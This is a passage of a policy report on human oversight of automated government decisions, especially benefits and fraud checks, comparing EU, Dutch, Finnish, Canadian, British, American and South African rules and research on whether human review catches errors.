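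She also needs enough time. The authority does not set a number of minutes because the time needed depends on the decision. She must have the power to reject the result in practice as well as on paper. A manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change it in the system, lacks that power. The organisation should hold officials responsible for their work without punishing them for every mistaken override.

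Several suggestions from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens match methods that researchers have used. An agency can have officials decide some cases before they see the software's result, mix randomly chosen cases with those the software selected, or plant misleading data to see whether officials notice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests counting how often officials override the software, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It warns that monitoring can make officials reluctant to question the software.

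In its 2024 advice, the authority wrote that the official must understand how the selection works and be able to judge whether it was justified in a particular case. This requirement conflicts with the common precaution of hiding the risk rating from officials. At the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, officials do not see the rating, so they can judge the claim independently but cannot judge the selection. An agency could partly reconcile the two aims by training officials in how the model works and showing them the rating only after they have recorded a provisional decision.

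The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and others. The official must have the technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is unusual in such guidance. An official who has the time and information to find errors may still ignore them if her employer rewards her for the number of debts she recovers. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system decides alone and to arrange oversight accordingly.

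None of this is binding law. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, and the Dutch authority says that its questions are not a checklist. But a court or regulator can draw specific questions from both documents when an agency claims that a person was meaningfully involved.

### Oversight and data under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system, as a benefits agency does after buying one. An agency that builds its own system can be both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

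| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its results, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Data | Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete | Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as the deployer controls them |
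| Feedback loops | If the system keeps learning in use, reduce the risk that biased results shape its later inputs | No separate duty, but must monitor the system in use |

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may have little effect, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop professionals from discriminating against women.

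The deployer's duty on input data works better for a whole population of cases than for a single claim, because a set of incomes can be representative even if the figure for one woman is three years old. The GDPR's accuracy rule, which still applies, is her main protection. The provider's duty on training data is more useful against selective records. If a fraud model is trained only on claims that an earlier model flagged, the provider will have trouble showing that the data represent all claims.

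Baum and Laux note that readers often take Article 22 of the GDPR to require a person in the loop. They interpret human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as a role on the loop, for someone prepared and equipped to intervene. A required signature can therefore put a person in the loop without providing the oversight Article 14 demands.

Much of the software in this field will fall outside these duties. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, so the Swedish program that reuses old incomes would probably not count as AI. The preamble also says that systems tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. An agency could automate millions of decisions on outdated data without any duty under the Act to let anyone oversee them.

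The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Benefits software counts as stand-alone. Systems already in use may have longer. Before the amendment, *Article 111, EU AI Act* gave providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

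### Finland and Canada

Finland reformed its administrative law in 2023 to give automated decisions a clear legal basis. An authority may let software decide a case if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must have written the software's decision rules in advance, based on the applicable law. This excludes models that learn their own rules from past cases, but a rule-based system may grant or refuse a claim without anyone reading it.

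In return, the authority has duties covering the whole system. It must document how the process works and who is responsible for it, test it before use, monitor the quality of its decisions and correct errors. It must formally approve the system before putting it into use and tell people when software has decided their case. A person who receives an automated decision must generally be able to request a free review, which the authority may not let software decide. The authority need not offer a review if it has granted the person's original request in full and nobody else is affected.

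The Finnish approach avoids the pretence that an official has considered a case when she has only clicked "approve". Its weakness lies in the step before the software decides, because whether a case needs individual consideration may depend on a fact missing from the record, such as a parent's right to keep an earlier income. Finnish authorities must still investigate every case sufficiently, but the rules on automation do not oblige an official to verify each figure. Testing would reveal a badly written rule, but the authority would have to compare some records with another source as part of its monitoring to find correct rules applied to old data.

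Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, requires more human involvement when the possible harm is greater. It also covers software that only assists an official. The department using the system answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement |
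|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at defined points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | People intervene at defined points and make the final decision |

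The directive requires departments to validate that the data they collect and use are relevant, accurate and up to date. They must also monitor outcomes and offer people a way to challenge decisions. However, the levels are based on the expected impact of decisions, not on how reliable the records are. A low-impact system with poor data might need an official more often than a high-impact system with excellent data. Over millions of cases, small and reversible errors can also add up to a large loss, especially if the people affected never notice.

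### Britain and the United States

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, the change came into force on 5 February 2026. UK law no longer generally prohibits significant automated decisions. An organisation may make them if it informs the person, lets her comment, provides human intervention when she asks for it and allows her to contest the result.

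A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. Software may use such data to make a significant decision on its own only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The rule affects decisions on disability benefits, which depend on health data, but an agency with suitable legislation could still automate them.

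The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. But a minister can, with Parliament's approval, specify that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to exclude token signatures or to declare a weak form of review sufficient.

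The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says the rules can cover simple software without AI, so they reach systems that the EU's AI Act leaves out. Its draft guidance requires active human involvement, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO's 2026 draft impact assessment for that guidance cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

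In the United States, the rules for federal agencies come from the White House rather than a general statute. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 rules with memorandum M-25-21. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. The impact assessment must cover the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose.

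Under the memorandum, people should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but an official does not have to approve every decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards in writing. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not directly govern a state-run unemployment insurance system such as Michigan's MiDAS.

### A South African court and the grant databases

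A South African court considered a case in which an agency trusted its databases over the applicant. The country introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic for adults with almost no income. By early 2025 it paid 370 rand a month to people with incomes below 624 rand. The South African Social Security Agency accepted applications only online and automatically compared them with government records, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and with money entering the applicant's bank account.

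The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's regulations. They argued that the databases were often out of date and that the bank check counted money passing through an account as income. A woman who receives a loan, or money from a relative to buy food for several people, may seem to exceed the limit although she earns nothing. Her bank record is correct, but it does not measure her income.

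On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in the challengers' favour. It held that accepting only online applications was unlawful, as was defining income so broadly that it included occasional payments. It also rejected the ban on new evidence in appeals, which stopped applicants who appealed against a refusal from submitting the document that would prove the record wrong. An official who took part in the appeal would have had the same faulty information as the software.

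The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa, such an application normally suspends a court's order until the application is decided, so such a ruling does not immediately help the people the checks excluded. The court's reasoning is still useful for judging other systems because the court considered whether applicants could correct the data, not just whether they had a right to appeal.

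### Whether a signature is enough

If the law only requires a person to take part, an agency can comply by having someone sign, as Ben Green argues in his review of oversight policies. The signature may even leave the claimant worse off. If the agency convinces a court that a person was meaningfully involved, Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant loses the rights specific to automated decisions, including the right to have someone else review the decision.

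Newer rules guard against this in different ways. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how much influence the score has, even if a person formally makes the decision. Under the British reform and the Dutch guidance, it is whether the human involvement was meaningful, and the AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority. Finland allows some cases to be decided without anyone considering them individually and regulates the system instead.

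Legal tests of the quality of human review are better than a rule that only requires a person to be involved, but they are hard to enforce from case files. A file shows when an official approved a claim, but seldom whether she opened the income record or would have noticed a mistake in it. The Dutch tax administration could not even say for every selection tool whether a person intervened. An agency that wants to prove meaningful review must therefore deliberately collect evidence of it, such as officials' provisional decisions or records of whether they caught planted errors.

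The Finnish solution does not depend on proving that an official paid attention, but much of its protection for individuals begins only when someone requests a review. To find errors in cases where nobody does, an agency has to examine those cases too. German tax law, for example, requires full checks of randomly selected cases.

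## Public trust and oversight of the whole arrangement

Agencies keep officials involved in automated decisions partly to catch errors and partly to reassure the public. Human checks can achieve one without the other, so each effect needs its own evidence.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, used an online experiment with 572 members of a German survey panel to measure how much human control reassures people. Each participant read about 250 words on how the EU divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. The final paragraph varied, saying either that politicians decided alone, that software did, or that politicians passed a budget that software had proposed.

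The numbers in the table are effect sizes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

| What participants rated | Software alone, compared with politicians alone | Both together, compared with politicians alone | Both together, compared with software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the decision | Lower (0.25) | Lower (0.13) | Higher (0.13) |
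| Fairness of the process | Lower (0.15) | No clear difference | Higher (0.19) |
| Chance of reaching the budget's goals | Lower (0.11) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the budget | Lower (0.15) | No clear difference | Higher (0.15) |

Giving politicians the final say made up for most of what participants disliked about the software, but they still felt citizens had less influence than when politicians decided alone. Even with politicians deciding alone, citizens' influence scored only 1.9 out of 5.

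The panel was not representative of Germany. Its members answer surveys out of interest, and 59 percent of the participants had higher education. Setting the EU budget also means choosing between political priorities, whereas a benefits office applies existing rules to one person. Someone who objects to software setting political priorities may not mind it checking an applicant's income.

### People who could receive the decision

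In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let property to holidaymakers about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Nineteen judged the decision-maker's competence partly by whether a person took part in the decision. Twenty wanted the city to base its decision on relevant facts and tell them which rule they had broken. One said that the size of his flat and a neighbour's complaint proved nothing.

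The researchers then asked 223 people online to judge a scenario from the owner's point of view. In one version, a civil servant examined the software's result and decided whether to send a warning letter. In the other, the software's result triggered the letter.

Participants rated the version with the civil servant higher on competence, integrity and goodwill. The civil servant's role accounted for 32 percent of the variation in competence ratings, 24 percent in integrity ratings and 18 percent in goodwill ratings. By the same measure, the largest effect in the German experiment accounts for about 6 percent. Participants also rated the version with the civil servant about 1.25 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale. They still doubted the city's goodwill, which they rated at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3.

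Earlier comparisons were inconclusive, and two found no significant difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person in those studies mostly supervised the software, while the civil servant in their own study made the decision. If so, an official who makes the decision (in the loop) reassures people more than one who supervises the software (on the loop). The difference could also come from how they measured fairness, since they first asked about the decision-maker's qualities.

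Participants who agreed with the city's rental rules rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher, so an agency that surveys the public about its software may partly be measuring support for the law the software applies.

Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Aljuneidi and others on renewing expired identity cards, in which participants, like the interviewees, wanted a justification. In a study of private loans, however, people were content to learn what they could change to get a different answer. Yurrita and colleagues think people may demand reasons in the public sector because they have no alternative to the state, whereas a borrower can try another bank.

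### Acceptance without accuracy

Neither experiment tested whether the human role improved the decisions. The German participants saw the same budget in every version and accepted it less when software alone had drawn it up. Participants in the rental study judged the civil servant's competence from a description of the process. Two agencies could truthfully give the same description even if officials at one corrected half the wrong decisions and those at the other corrected none.

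Combining people and software does not reliably make decisions more accurate. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy in decision tasks but improved results in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to lose accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person.

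That finding uses a demanding comparison. Suppose officials alone are right in 80 percent of cases, software alone in 90 percent and the two together in 87 percent. The review would count this as a loss because 87 is below 90, although decisions would be better than before the agency bought the software. An agency should compare 87 with 80 when deciding whether to introduce the software, and with 90 when deciding whether to keep the officials' review.

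### Green's case against relying on human review

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws on human review reassure the public without protecting it. He examined 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten texts about disputed American risk scores used in criminal justice and by the Allegheny child welfare hotline.

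| Main requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions by software alone | 20 | A token signature avoids the limit, and most high-stakes systems already involve a person |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | People often override the software in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | The documents do not define it precisely, and its usual elements seldom improve decisions |

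Human oversight is usually expected to include the power to disagree with the software, an understanding of how it works and attention to all the relevant information. Green cites evidence against each. American judges who could disagree with a risk score often did so to detain people the software recommended releasing, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

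Green found the documents through recent legislation, academic work, news stories and material from the agencies and companies behind the risk scores. The documents are not a random sample, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Legislators have added more specific duties since 2022, including those in the EU's AI Act.

Green's second objection concerns blame. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such an unreliable system.

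A requirement for human review lets an agency defend its software in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as a second opinion that staff would review.

Green finds a similar contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to consider it if it must not affect the sentence.

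Better reviewers would not address every public objection. Someone who thinks the police should never use facial recognition is not objecting mainly to its errors, and effective review would make the system harder for them to oppose.

### Justifying the system before using it

Green does not want agencies to remove the officials and let the software run alone. He wants the agency's leaders to justify the whole arrangement before they adopt it. The process would work roughly as follows:

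1. The agency rules out uses that no degree of accuracy could make acceptable.
2. It assesses how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the software has earned trust through open, rigorous tests. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.
3. If people and software are to share the work, the agency tests whether people can do the checking that the plan assigns to them. Researchers start with members of the public, because such experiments are quick, and then test officials.
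4. The agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it.
5. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring how officials use the software, for example by checking their overrides for racial differences.

The second step gives a default for each kind of decision. If the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement, the software should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, officials should decide alone. In mixed cases, officials decide by default, and the agency adds software only where research shows that it helps.

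A single benefit can involve more than one of these kinds of decision. Calculating a Swedish parent's payment from her income needs no judgement, but deciding whether the payment can still be based on an earlier income often does. The agency would have to apply Green's test to groups of claims and have a routing rule that distinguishes those groups. The agency would also have to test the software on old records, because a program that calculates correctly from last month's income can look trustworthy in a trial and still underpay someone whose record is three years old.

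Green's example of an approval process is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. A department must first publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, which the council discusses at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the US procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

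The surveys suggest a risk in this last stage. If people rate a decision-maker as more competent simply because an official takes part, voters and councillors may approve a weak system for that reason, which Green distrusts. They would need to see the results of step three, including how many errors the officials missed.

### Cost, delay and reviewers who catch errors

Testing reviewers costs far less than employing them. If an agency tests its reviewers with 100 planted errors that each take an hour to prepare, the test needs about 120 hours in total, less than 1 percent of the time it takes to review 100,000 claims at ten minutes each. Outside experts, publication and public meetings are likely to cost more. A small municipality might not be able to afford the full procedure for every minor program, and Green would require it only for uses whose stakes are above some threshold.

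Delay can also hurt people if the existing process is bad. Suppose officials working by hand make 5,000 errors a year. If the new arrangement would make 4,000, six months of testing allows 500 avoidable errors. If it would make 8,000, the same delay prevents 1,500. Testing is worth the wait if the chance of the higher error rate is above one in four, assuming that the tests reveal which rate is correct and that the agency would otherwise have taken six months to notice the problem. If it would have taken longer, a smaller risk justifies the delay. A small trial in which nobody loses a payment can shorten the wait.

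The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that Allegheny call workers overrode many faulty scores. In a later experiment on default judgments, law students corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Child protection teams in Colorado used a risk score selectively, and there were signs of less harm to children.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence. A benefits official can often look up last month's wages, so she is more likely to recognise an error if the agency gives her the source and the time. This is a reason to expect better results in some benefit offices, but each agency would still have to show that its own officials achieve them.

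Tests before adoption also have a limit. In Allegheny, the scores went wrong because database queries failed during normal operation. An experiment with correctly calculated scores could not have shown how workers would respond to that fault, so the monitoring in step five matters as much as the approval in step four.

People can continue to believe that human review works despite evidence against it. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by two American advocacy organisations, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) state that human oversight improves outcomes and cite an article in which Green argues nearly the opposite. Later in the report, they describe the research more cautiously and note that people struggle to judge an algorithm's advice even with training.

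### Who acts, and what record proves it

To keep a system sound for years after its initial approval, an agency needs people with continuing duties, and records that let someone else verify whether they carried them out.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A senior official with power to stop the system | Signed decisions to start, continue or stop it |
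| Approval of process changes | The owner, after hearing from staff who handle the claims | The old and new steps, the reason for the change and its expected effect on claimants |
| Enough trained staff | Managers | Caseloads, time per case and results on cases with known errors |
| Log of corrections and overrides | Reviewing officials | What was wrong, which source showed it and whether anyone corrected the data |
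| Public register | The agency | The current version, test results and error rates, all with dates |
| Outside audit | Auditors with access to case files | Their findings and the agency's reply |
| Notice and appeal | The agency, then an official who did not make the decision | Dates of the notice and of any cut in payment, and the result of the appeal |

HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of Child Benefit enquiries without a named owner or a formal risk assessment. The earlier design, which had the check in the right place, might have passed Green's procedure. The owner therefore also has to approve later changes to the order of the checks, the data sources and the thresholds.

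Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dedicated jobs for officials, with enough time and support to analyse the software's decisions and overturn them where necessary. They add that nobody yet knows what training these officials need, so agencies must monitor whether their chosen approach works. The rate at which officials detect realistic planted errors is better evidence of this than a certificate of attendance.

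A log of overrides should distinguish changed decisions from corrected records. If an official disregards an outdated income figure and grants the right benefit but leaves the record uncorrected, the software may use the same figure in the next decision. The log should also include a random sample of cases in which officials agreed with the software, because overrides alone don't show the errors they missed.

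Registers inform outsiders only if they include the results of assessments. de Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola, the rule-based tool for welfare claims, confirms that the city assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights, but omits the findings. Participants from civil society organisations could not tell who had taken part in the assessments, when they took place or whether they still applied to the current version. An ombudsman employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power."

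Compiling a register can still help the agency itself. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen in which registers prompted organisations to list their systems and identify the risks. They also warn critics that documentation burdens understaffed public bodies. An entry with an error rate and a date would serve outsiders better than several pages of general description, and might take less work.

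Outside auditors can look for problems that the agency has not measured, as the Swedish and German auditors did when they recalculated incomes and reopened random tax cases. They would have missed the errors they found if they had reviewed only documents. They needed access to individual files, enough time to check them and the freedom to publish their results.

Notice and appeal are the last steps in the process, but they should happen before the person affected loses anything. Suppose an agency suspects that 100 people are not entitled to the 100 euros they each receive a month, but 60 of them are. If the agency gives a month's notice and keeps paying everyone, it wrongly pays 4,000 euros to the other 40, some of which it may recover. If it stops the payments at once, it withholds 6,000 euros from people who are entitled to the money and may need it for rent.

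In the United States, people subject to a benefits decision are generally entitled to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe how these protections fail in practice. Notices are vague or contradictory, and clarifying one can take several trips to an office or hours on the phone. Few claimants have a lawyer, and agencies sometimes withhold details of the software as intellectual property. Hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different result because it has replaced the criteria they once applied. An appeal can correct a bad record only if the claimant learns which record the agency used and the officer is allowed to accept evidence against it.

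### How an outdated record could pass through a Dutch city

The hypothetical failure in the Dutch study, in which a caseworker misses an outdated record, does not end with the wrongful refusal. De Troya and colleagues followed the consequences further, using interviews, workshops and the city's internal assessment. Nobody has observed this sequence, but each step fits what they learned about the city's procedures:

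1. A register contains an old detail, either because the citizen has not reported a change or because of a technical fault, and the caseworker accepts Avola's recommendation to refuse.
2. The citizen complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case.
3. The city does not track error rates, so staff may treat each complaint separately and miss a pattern.
4. The citizen turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the city tested Avola. The internal assessment mentions legal tests before the software went into use but does not describe them.
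5. If an outside organisation considers going to court, it has no error figures with which to support the case.

The assessment included a question about which error measures the city used. Staff answered that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. A small error rate can still affect many people. In Sweden, about half a percent of the decisions that reused old incomes came to 40,000 decisions a year. A municipal employee said the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly. The company that built Avola may have tested it more rigorously than the city's document shows.

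The error in this citizen's case is in a register that other offices may also use. Changing the program would therefore not help. Better documentation of the legal tests would not have helped either, because such tests establish whether the program follows the law, and here it does.

Citizens are the most likely to notice that a detail about them is out of date. An ombudsman employee asked whether citizens can tell which data about them the city uses. If the city sent the details and their dates with a proposed refusal, the citizen could correct them before losing any money. Quality-assurance staff already check cases in which the caseworker departed from Avola's recommendation, and they could also check a random sample of those in which the caseworker agreed.

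The study had only eight participants and left out Avola's developers and the citizens it affects. The findings can show where the safeguards might fail, but not how often they do.

### Oversight with fewer staff

Human oversight takes staff, and some agencies are losing them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture. He told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was untenable in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore." An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and supported keeping people in the loop.

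Rojas was talking about AI tools and agents in general, not about decisions on benefits. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good framework for managing risk, and he wanted the agency to give them minimal access and monitor them constantly. Those precautions suit a computer network, where an intruder may cause unusual activity. A benefits agency that relied on the same monitoring would miss an outdated income figure, because it causes no unusual activity.

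Staff cuts make it harder to review every case, but they do not rule out checking a random sample. A sample of 300 thorough checks can usually detect an error rate of 1 percent. At an hour per check, this takes one official about two months. An agency that cannot spare that time has no sound basis for telling the public that people oversee its software, and by Green's standard it should not adopt a system whose safety depends on human oversight.

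The UK's Department for Work and Pensions already uses several of these arrangements for its Universal Credit advances model, including published assessments, hidden risk ratings and random referrals of low-risk cases. It has also answered questions from Parliament, but Green argues that an accountable body should approve such a model before it is used.

The department lacks the evidence described in Green's third step because it judges the model's flags by whether officials agree with them. To find out how often the model and the officials were both wrong, the department would need a second, independent examination of some of the same requests, including ones that officials had approved.
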